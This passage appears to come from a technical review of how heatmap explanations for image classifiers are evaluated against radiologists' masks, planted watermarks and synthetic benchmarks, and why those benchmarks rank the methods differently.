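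*Saliency-Bench* also measures faithfulness, with an insertion test. The test starts from a blank image, adds the real pixels back in order of their heatmap score, and averages the probability of the class over the steps. In the man-or-woman task, Integrated Gradients and RISE matched the annotators' masks equally well, with an IoU of 0.34 each, but their insertion scores were 0.36 and 0.85. Occlusion had an IoU of only 0.13 but an insertion score of 0.68. The insertion test isn't neutral, because it comes from the paper that introduced RISE and suits maps made of large smooth regions. Still, these results show that a heatmap's mask score can be a poor measure of whether the pixels it marks support the prediction.

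*GTX*, by Ji, Xue and colleagues, collects annotations for images, text and time series. Its images come from MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of factory products and materials, such as bottles, screws and carpet. Of the 5,350 images, 1,256 show a defect, and annotators marked the defective pixels. Ji and colleagues trained a defect detector and applied four attribution methods to it, using the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall.

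| | Defect pixels marked | Other pixels marked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21% | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 15% | 10% |
| SHAP | 27% | 18% |
| LIME | 43% | 28% |

The four methods missed between 57% and 85% of the defect pixels, a result that Ji and colleagues stress. But a method that marks more of the image will miss less of the defect, even if it marks pixels at random. All four methods marked defect pixels about one and a half times as often as other pixels. By that comparison, LIME, which missed the least, was no better than Integrated Gradients, which missed the most, and none was far from chance. A blank map would have a pixel accuracy of about 96%, compared with 86% for the gradient and 89% for Integrated Gradients.

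### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In October 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a much more thorough study of chest X-rays in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Harvard Medical School summed up its message in the headline "Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time". The study's main advance was to measure how well radiologists agree with each other, which provides a baseline for the heatmaps' scores.

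Saporta and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and tested them on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. They studied ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the ground-truth outlines of every finding. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

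Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. They used three network designs for the first three methods and one for the rest, and averaged the maps of several trained networks. They turned each map into a region with an automatic threshold and computed its IoU with the ground truth. They also computed the hit rate, which is the same measure as the pointing game. They scored only findings that were present and that the classifier had detected, so that missed diagnoses would not lower a map's score.

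Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than that of the three radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The IoU was significantly lower for five of the ten findings, and the hit rate for seven. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower.

The shape and size of the findings explain much of the pattern. Maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. When a patient had several separate spots, the map often covered them with one large blob. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the cause. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each grid cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels across.

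Support devices are the most striking case. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969. (AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the map's highest point was on a device only 35.5% of the time, while the radiologists' points were on one more than 90% of the time. One possible reason is that tubes are thin, which makes them hard to locate with a coarse map. Another is that the annotators were told to leave out heart monitor wires and stickers on the skin. A classifier may well use these, since patients with tubes in their chest are often on a monitor. A map that marked the wires would then be faithful to the classifier but count as a miss.

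The maps had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, with a difference of 128.1% for consolidation. Consolidation is a hazy area without a clear edge, and radiologists outline it differently, so a large blob may overlap the ground truth better than a careful outline in a slightly different place. The result is fairly good evidence that the ground-truth mask for consolidation is uncertain, but weak evidence that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a radiologist does.

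The IoU also rose with the classifier's confidence (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings). Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the classifier is confident. Part of the correlation probably comes from the scoring, because for this analysis they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off. In a separate analysis of hits and misses, limited to findings that were present, higher confidence went with more hits for only four of the ten findings.

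Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion with a wider set of tests in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They checked whether the maps from eight methods, applied to two public collections of radiology images, located the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomised, stayed similar when the same network was retrained, and stayed similar across network designs. Every method failed at least one test. The last two tests are debatable as measures of faithfulness, since equally accurate networks can use different pixels. For locating abnormalities, Arun and colleagues recommend a model trained to detect or outline them, and this advice doesn't depend on the last two tests.

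### The same method with hit rates of 3% and 58%

When a heatmap misses the lesion, the method, the classifier or both may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues describe three cases that score equally badly. In the first, a good method is applied to a classifier that relies on something else in the image, and the heatmap does its job by exposing the shortcut. In the second, which they call a nightmare, a bad method is applied to a classifier that uses the lesion, and someone may reject a sound classifier because of a bad map. In the third, both the method and the classifier are bad.

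Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) tested this worry experimentally in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert in the same way as Saporta and colleagues. They then made two more versions of it, one whose Grad-CAM maps fall inside the radiologists' masks as far as possible and one whose maps fall outside them. They did this for atelectasis and for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the space between the lungs.

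| Version of the classifier | AUC, atelectasis | Hit rate, atelectasis | AUC, cardiomediastinum | Hit rate, cardiomediastinum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps moved into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps moved out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses Grad-CAM with the same X-rays and masks, and the classifiers are about equally accurate, but the hit rate can be 0.03, 0.11 or 0.58 depending on the classifier. A hit rate therefore measures the combination of Grad-CAM and a particular classifier, not Grad-CAM alone.

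The experiment doesn't establish Baniecki and colleagues' stronger conclusion that such tests primarily measure the quality of the classifier, because the hit rates can't distinguish between two explanations. The three versions may really use different parts of the X-ray, in which case the masks did measure something about the classifiers. Or the versions may use much the same pixels and differ mainly in the maps Grad-CAM produces. This is possible because the extra training acted on the maps themselves, and a map can change while the predictions stay the same, as the shifted logits showed.

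The effect was also smaller for other methods. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with four methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on three network designs. The share of the map's score inside the mask differed by at most 0.174 between the version with maps moved in and the version with maps moved out. The largest difference came from SmoothGrad on a vision transformer (a network that compares patches of the image with each other), where the two versions had almost the same AUC, 0.724 and 0.723. The results for LRP barely changed, but the extra training worked poorly with it, so this is weak evidence about whether LRP is robust. Their original classifier also had different scores from the one in Saporta and colleagues' study, which they attribute to implementation details, but the wide spread in the table above doesn't depend on matching that study.

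Saporta and colleagues ranked seven heatmap methods on one network, so any difference in score must come from the methods. The ranking shows which method best locates the lesion with that classifier, but it shows which is most faithful only if the classifier uses the lesion. If the classifier uses the monitor wires instead, the most faithful method should rank last.

In brain scans, a tumour mask may cover the evidence for one disease but not for another. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, which took up similar shares of the image (3.9% and 4.7%). Their method's heatmaps peaked inside the tumour for 75.1% of the meningiomas but only 23.6% of the gliomas. They suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for each. A meningioma has a sharp edge and looks fairly uniform, so its identifying features are mostly inside the outline. A glioma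 grows into the surrounding tissue and causes swelling, and a classifier may use the swelling, which lies outside the mask. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by altering the swelling. Saporta and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that heatmaps do worse on irregular shapes whatever evidence the classifier uses.

Masks drawn around a disease also can't be used to check the heatmap for a false alarm, because there is no disease to outline, although a doctor would particularly like to know what caused the error. They don't cover signs that consist of something missing, either. Radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest, and they rule out fluid around the lungs because its typical pattern isn't there.

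### When the mask itself is wrong

A mask may also record the object's location inaccurately, and even a small error matters a lot when the object is small. Suppose an object is a square 30 pixels wide, and the annotator draws a mask of the right shape but 5 pixels too far to the left. A heatmap that covered the object perfectly would have an IoU of only 0.71 with this mask. If the object were 300 pixels wide, the same error would give an IoU of 0.97.

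In *Contrastive Mask Fidelity*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) audited the human-drawn masks in ten collections of aerial and satellite images. For each pair of an image and a class, such as "road", they compared the annotators' mask with one produced by a segmentation model. They blurred everything outside each mask to make one image and everything inside it to make another. A separate model that matches images with text then scored how strongly each image showed the class. A good mask should keep the evidence for the class in the first image and remove it from the second, so they rated the mask with the larger difference between the two scores as better.

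The model's mask beat the human one in 56.6% of 10,731 pairs, but the result depended heavily on the class. The model's mask won in 84.6% of the pairs with cars in one collection and 76.2% of those with roads in another. In a third collection, the human mask won in about three quarters of the pairs with urban land. Cao and colleagues explain that annotators simplify the crisp edges of buildings and roads into polygons and leave out thin structures. Convention partly determines the border of an urban area, so the annotator knows something the image doesn't show.

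These percentages aren't error rates, because a mask can lose a comparison and still be good enough. The judging model can also be wrong. Three experts looked at 300 pairs without knowing which mask was which, and the automatic verdict matched their majority in 81.0% of the 279 pairs that had one. Agreement was 89.3% for man-made objects and 70.5% for land without clear borders. The method was also poor at detecting masks that were slightly too large. When Cao and colleagues deliberately enlarged the human masks, it chose the original only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

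For heatmaps, annotation error that depends on class is more worrying than the average error. Random slips add noise to every method's score, but if annotators regularly draw one class carelessly, a method that follows the object's edges closely will score lower than a vaguer one. Radiologists' masks on X-rays can also differ substantially from the ground truth. The second group's highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. A heatmap with an IoU of 0.7 on that finding would be about as good as an expert, but would look mediocre against a target of 1. The hit rate is more forgiving because it only checks whether a single point falls inside the ground truth. The radiologists' points did so more than 90% of the time for the enlarged heart and three other findings, so they agreed on the location even when they disagreed about the edges.

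A mask that keeps only the regions marked by at least half of the experts is clean, but it hides how uncertain each part was. If two of four radiologists mark a region, it counts as fully part of the nodule, whereas pooled masks like those of Mohseni and colleagues would give it a value of 0.5.

### Should a heatmap agree with people?

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that annotators' labels can't test faithfulness applies to every mask in this section. Baniecki and colleagues accept it and propose using masks to test the classifier instead of the explanation method. If a method is already known to be faithful, the overlap between its maps and the annotations can show whether the classifier relies on the right features. They add that a mismatch isn't always a fault, and cite a study of medical images in which networks and human experts relied on different features. A classifier that has found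 a real pattern unknown to radiologists should get a low score against radiologists' masks.

Others think that agreement with people matters in itself. Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility is as important as faithfulness, since people have to read the maps. In their view, even an explanation that isn't strictly faithful can give a user valuable insights. Ji and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a feature attribution should identify the features that cause the true label. They acknowledge that this differs from finding out what the model has learned. They imagine a doctor using such a map to explain a diagnosis instead of asking a specialist.

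This is partly right, because a map that scatters its score over thousands of unconnected pixels may be perfectly faithful and still useless to a radiologist with two minutes to spare. If the reader only wants to see where the lesion is, it doesn't matter how the map found it. But a map valued for finding the lesion is being used as a detector, and Arun and colleagues' advice then applies. A model trained to outline lesions will usually find them better, and nobody will mistake its output for the reasons behind a classifier's diagnosis. The doctor in Ji and colleagues' example is at risk of that mistake. If the classifier based its diagnosis on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a map that points to the lesion makes the diagnosis look better founded than it is.

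Ayyar and colleagues' results show that a map can be plausible without reflecting the prediction. They measured plausibility on the photographs of Mexican buildings by correlating several methods' maps with the record of where people looked. Attention rollout multiplies together a vision transformer's internal attention weights and ignores the predicted class, so it would give the same map whichever style the network predicted. Its average correlation was still 0.41, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which does depend on the class. Their own best method reached 0.49.

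Masks are also an imperfect measure of plausibility. Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the scores from pooled masks and 0.27 with the scores from outlines. Pooled masks therefore predict people's ratings better, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. People also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones in ways that the mask scores didn't justify. They were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that marked background, although marked background is the warning sign for someone looking for shortcuts. Mohseni and colleagues say that their masks aren't meant to measure fidelity to the model, and they assume that the explanations are already faithful.

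A drawn mask bears on a heatmap's faithfulness only if nothing outside the mask carries information about the label. In that case, a classifier that is accurate on new images must be using something inside the mask, so a heatmap that puts most of its score outside is wrong about the classifier.

How close a dataset comes to this condition depends on how people collected it. The factory photographs in *GTX* are good candidates because a scratched screw and a perfect one look alike except for the scratch, though a change of lighting between batches could also reveal the label. The pancreas scans in *Saliency-Bench* are poor candidates because the scans with tumours come from one collection and the healthy ones from another, which Zhang and colleagues warn may have introduced a bias. A classifier could do well by recognising the collection, for example from the scanner's settings, without using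 the tumour that the radiologist outlined. Neither the mask nor the classifier's accuracy on further scans from the same two collections would reveal this.

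## Images in which the evidence has been planted

In the pancreas scans, nobody can tell whether pixels outside the tumour also reveal the label. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which pixels carry the label. They usually add a feature such as a watermark to ordinary photographs, then assign the labels so that no classifier can do well without using that feature.

### Making the watermark necessary

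Adding a watermark to one class isn't enough. Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two similar seabirds, the common tern and Forster's tern, and every photograph of a common tern has a watermark. The classifier may learn to use the watermark, the bird or both, and its accuracy won't show which. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by spoiling the original labels first:

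1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species. With r = 0.8, about 800 of 1,000 common terns keep their label and the other 200 become "Forster's tern".
2. Change part of the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled "common tern" and leaving the others alone.
3. Train a classifier on the changed images and new labels, and measure its accuracy on test images made in the same way.

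A classifier that ignores the watermark but recognises every bird gives the right label with probability r. If r is below 0.5, it does better by always naming the other species, which is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most max(r, 1 − r), while a classifier that uses the watermark can reach 100%. With more than two classes, the maximum expected accuracy without the watermark is the highest probability of any original class being given any new label.

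A classifier can also beat the ceiling by luck if the test set is small. Let N be the number of test images, p the accuracy it achieves and p* the ceiling. The probability of doing at least that well without the watermark is no more than

Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N. The sum is the chance of getting at least pN heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p*. Zhou and colleagues used 100 test images of each species, so N is 200 for a pair, and an accuracy of 95% means 190 correct answers.

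| | Ceiling without the watermark | Chance of at least 190 correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| r = 0.8 | 80% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Luck cannot explain the result in either case. A smaller lead over the ceiling would be much weaker evidence. With r = 0.8, for example, a classifier that ignored the watermark would have about a 4% chance of reaching 85% accuracy.

When r = 0.8, high accuracy shows that the classifier uses the watermark on some images, but the bird also helps predict the label, so the classifier may use both. When r = 0.5, the species does not help predict the label, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the watermark.

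The mask must cover more than the watermark. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom. A classifier can recognise the second class by checking that the top is empty, and a faithful heatmap would mark that empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a mask that covers every region that any of the manipulations could have changed, which they call the joint effective region. If the watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, the mask includes the whole rectangle, even in photographs that have no watermark.

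### How much of the heatmap fell on the planted region

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and trained networks from scratch to tell similar species apart. They used five manipulations: blurring the outer part of the image, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe and adding a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. For those networks, they measured mass accuracy, which is the share of each heatmap's total score (ignoring signs) that falls inside the joint region. They expected it to be close to 100%.

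SHAP did better than Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, putting an average of 69% of its score on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A uniform map would have put 40% there, so SHAP's maps carried information, but nearly a third of their score was still on pixels that could not have helped the classifier. Every method's results also depended on the type of manipulation, which a user looking for an unknown artefact can't know in advance.

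The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and predicts the other class when it finds none. LIME greys out patches of an image, which can hide an existing watermark but can't add one to a clean photograph. Someone viewing the heatmap of an unmarked photograph may therefore see the bird highlighted and never suspect that the network relies on watermarks.

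In further experiments, they tracked the heatmaps during training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the manipulation, so the share of attribution inside the manipulated region should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. They also varied how visible the manipulations were. SHAP highlighted large watermarks better than small ones, although people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. The other combinations of method and manipulation showed no consistent trend as visibility changed.

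Finally, they raised r from 0.5 to 1 in steps, which makes the bird more and more useful. How much credit the watermark deserves is then a matter of definition. They used the Shapley value, with accuracy as the payoff and two players, the manipulated region and the rest of the image. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with both players or with the manipulated region alone, ½ with neither, and at most r with the rest alone. Averaged over the two orders, the manipulated region contributes at least

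½[(1 − ½) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

The two players together contribute ½, so the region's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. For watermarks, the share SHAP assigned to the region fell as r rose, as it should, and so did the gradient's share for images that had the watermark. For the other manipulations, even SHAP's share didn't follow this pattern. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP divides up the output for one image, while this calculation divides up the accuracy over a whole dataset.

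The target of 100% is also slightly too strict when r is 0.5. Suppose the watermark adds 9 to a logit and the bird adds 1. The bird never changes the answer, but a faithful map of the logit should still give it a tenth of the score. This could explain a result of 90%, but hardly one of 69% when a uniform map gets 40%.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test a heatmap method before trusting it, by training a classifier that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. The test is more useful if the feature resembles the artefact the developer is worried about, because a method that highlights watermarks may still miss blur.

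### Objects pasted into scenes

An earlier benchmark compares classifiers with each other instead of trying to control which evidence one classifier uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) describes BAM, a dataset made by cutting objects out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes from another. BAM has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. Yang and Kim trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

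With the objects removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. So the objects matter far more to the object network, and a good heatmap method should give them a higher score there. Yang and Kim turned this idea into three tests:

- **Two networks, one image.** How much higher does the object score in the object network than in the scene network? Grad-CAM did best of the heatmap methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed in a related experiment and always showed the dog's edges.
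- **One network, two images.** For the scene network, a pasted dog is less useful than the bit of scene it covers. How often does the region score lower with the dog than without it? Grad-CAM and the gradient did best.
- **One network, two images with the same output.** Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it barely changed the scene network's logits. How often does the region's score change by less than 10%? Most methods gave the useless dog a much higher score in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the gradient were the exceptions.

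The gradient did well on the second and third tests but badly on the first. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on what the user needs. A map that ignores the image would never change, so it would pass the third test for the wrong reason.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) planted the evidence in the image backgrounds. They found that the heatmap methods they tested could reveal when a classifier relied on a spurious background. But people who used the maps failed to identify the defective classifiers and relied mostly on the classifiers' predictions.

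Zhou and colleagues object that these tests don't establish what the classifiers used. In the 2020 experiment, the images showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Because the classifier was accurate on backgrounds alone, the experimenters concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found it accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together, so a map that marked the animal could have been right. Also, cutting a dog out of an image leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still reveals that there was a dog.

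Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to BAM. In one of its experiments, only some kinds of scene contain a dog, and they argue that a scene classifier could ignore the dog and rely on the scene. Yang and Kim had measured whether this happened. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so the network was using it. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, the accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues add that a classifier may fail on an altered image because the image looks unfamiliar. This is a fair concern for objects on plain grey backgrounds, which BAM also uses, but less so for ordinary photographs of scenes with no object pasted in. BAM's basic comparison between the two networks still holds, although it gives no mask for checking any single heatmap.

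### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI, the question-answering benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses computer graphics instead of altered photographs. Each image shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface, and the network chooses one of 28 answers to each question. For its 10,000 images, the benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve counting objects, comparing them or working out their relative positions.

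Each image comes with about 14 questions. This helps to expose maps that always mark the most conspicuous solid, because they will be wrong for most of the questions. The background is the same in every image, so a network can't use it to work out the answer. The solids often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

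Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and LRP performed best, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 on the simple questions. Samek, one of the paper's three authors, also helped invent LRP, so other groups' tests would be a useful check on this result.

The mask for a simple question includes only the solid that the question is about. To find that solid, such as a small sphere, a network may have to check that the others aren't small spheres. A faithful map would then give the others some of the score, so a mass accuracy of 1 isn't quite the right target.

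### When several regions interact

Most planted tests make the classifier depend on one region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested what happens when it has to combine several. The images in their benchmark, SMERF, are black squares of 64 × 64 pixels. Each can contain a white letter A or B, a large white box and a small white box, which gives 12 possible combinations, counting those without a letter. They taught small networks seven different rules by choosing a label for each combination.

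Two of the rules use one object. In one, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present, and in the other it depends on whether the letter is A or B. A third rule gives 1 only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional, for example "if the large box is present, go by the small box, and otherwise go by the letter". Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every combination to check that it had learned the intended rule. This check is more informative than overall accuracy because the combinations differ by one object at a time.

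The study tested ten leading methods and counted a map as a success if more than half of its score fell on the objects that the rule used. On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. Even the better methods got worse when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, because part of the score moved to those objects.

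Every method did worse on the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged only just above one half, and Grad-CAM fell further. No method reached an IoU of 0.5 under any complex rule. In images with several objects, Integrated Gradients marked essentially all of them whatever the rule was, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Scores fell in the same way for larger networks and for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

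Some of this fall comes from the choice of ground truth. Under the conditional rule above, with the letter A meaning 0, an image that contains the large box and an A but no small box is labelled 0 because the large box is present and the small one isn't. The mask contains only the large box. But if you erase the large box, the letter determines the label, which is still 0. An occlusion map that gives the large box a score near zero would therefore describe the network's behaviour correctly and still fail the test. The absence of the small box also matters, but no mask can show that because the box could have been anywhere.

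The rule that requires both boxes avoids the first of these problems in images labelled 1, because removing either box changes the label and the letter never matters. Only one version of LRP put more than half of its score on the boxes in every such combination that included a letter. The other methods' failures in those images are good evidence against them.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

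All these tests compare the heatmap with a mask, so they assume that someone already knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider a more realistic problem, in which an engineer receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They ask whether a heatmap would reveal this.

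One study planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared with one class, such as hands of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. This test measures the network's use of the shortcut directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

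The heatmaps marked the tag when it was in the image, whether or not the network relied on it. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network does not | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
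| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding a tag that the network used, but it also highlighted the tag most strongly when the network ignored it. The scores themselves are hard to interpret without a null map, because the ideal map is mostly blank and any dark heatmap will somewhat resemble it. The small differences between networks that use the tag and networks that ignore it are more informative, and they suggest that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. For the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

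An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where a heatmap has no tag to mark. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on such images. For tags, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for most methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut. The lower figures alone don't establish this, since the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with and wouldn't know that the difference came from a shortcut, because two normal networks might differ just as much.

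In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without any explanation, they gave a classifier that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3, whether or not the experimenters had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people a little more cautious, but only the group that had been warned and used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a tag only if someone has thought of tags.

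*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and concludes more hopefully that some may be effective at detecting them. For anyone who suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues still give sound advice, which is to make heatmaps for the class that the shortcut is supposed to indicate, using images that contain it. Because of the false alarms, a highlighted feature still has to be tested by covering it up.

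A classifier with an implanted trigger, or trojan, gives a particular wrong answer whenever a certain feature appears in an image, and behaves normally otherwise. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) proposed using triggers as test cases. Casper and colleagues implanted 12 triggers of three types, including small patches, and tested 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to identify the trigger, even with images that contained it. In practice a user wouldn't have those images, so they also tested methods that generate new images to reveal what a network responds to.

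### An accurate classifier may use only part of the evidence

Planted evidence shows where a classifier could have found the label, but the classifier may not have used all of it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a dataset of two training images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The other has a disc in the centre and another near the bottom right. Both shapes in each image are associated with its label, so a mask of the planted evidence would include both.

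A network trained on these images classified them with 100% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues showed it only the shapes near the edge, it was still 100% accurate, but with only the central shapes its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The network had learned to use the shapes near the edge and ignore those in the centre. A faithful heatmap would therefore miss half of the mask, and one that marked everything would seem more faithful than it was.

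Two training images are an extreme case, and the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens with thousands. But it is well established that many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A network that recognises squares may use the whole square, its sides or only its corners. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

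Mass accuracy is also preferable to recall or IoU because, in the tests by Zhou and colleagues with r = 0.5, a map that puts most of its score outside the region is wrong whichever part of the region the classifier uses.

In a 2026 benchmark, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must be using the shapes. The paper assumes that the whole shape is the correct explanation and scores maps by their cosine similarity to it. For a filled square of 10 × 10 pixels, a map that marks only the 36 pixels along the border scores 0.6, and so does a map that marks the whole square and 178 background pixels. If the network recognises squares by their borders, the first map is perfect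 but scores no higher than the second, which is mostly wrong.

Another approach is to measure which of the planted parts the classifier uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this with computer-generated birds whose class depends on the combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. They reduce the birds to white silhouettes, remove one part at a time and run the classifier again. The fall in the output is that part's true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble the training data. This ground truth describes the classifier itself, and it holds even when the prediction is wrong. As with occlusion maps, though, two parts that are each enough for the label would both get an importance of zero.

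### Why the benchmarks rank methods differently

A reader who wants to know which method to use will get a different answer from each benchmark.

| | Planted evidence | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Small solids on grey | LRP | Grad-CAM |
| Yang and Kim | Large objects pasted into photographs | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
| Kim and colleagues | White shapes on black | LRP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation |
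| Adebayo and colleagues, known tag | Text tag on X-rays and photographs | Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |

Object size probably explains most of the disagreement about Grad-CAM. In BAM, the objects are between a third and half the size of the scene, large enough for Grad-CAM's coarse grid to cover well. Many of the objects in CLEVR-XAI are much smaller.

The black background in SMERF favours gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference input. Both methods always give black pixels a score of zero, so all of their score falls on the white objects, some of which are the right ones. The plain gradient does not have this advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below one half, even for the simple rules. LRP did well on both SMERF and CLEVR-XAI,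 which gives it some independent support, but both benchmarks use clean artificial images.

Guided Backpropagation has a mixed record because it tends to highlight edges. A text tag has sharp edges, so the method marks it clearly when the network uses it and nearly as clearly when the network doesn't. BAM was designed to detect this error.

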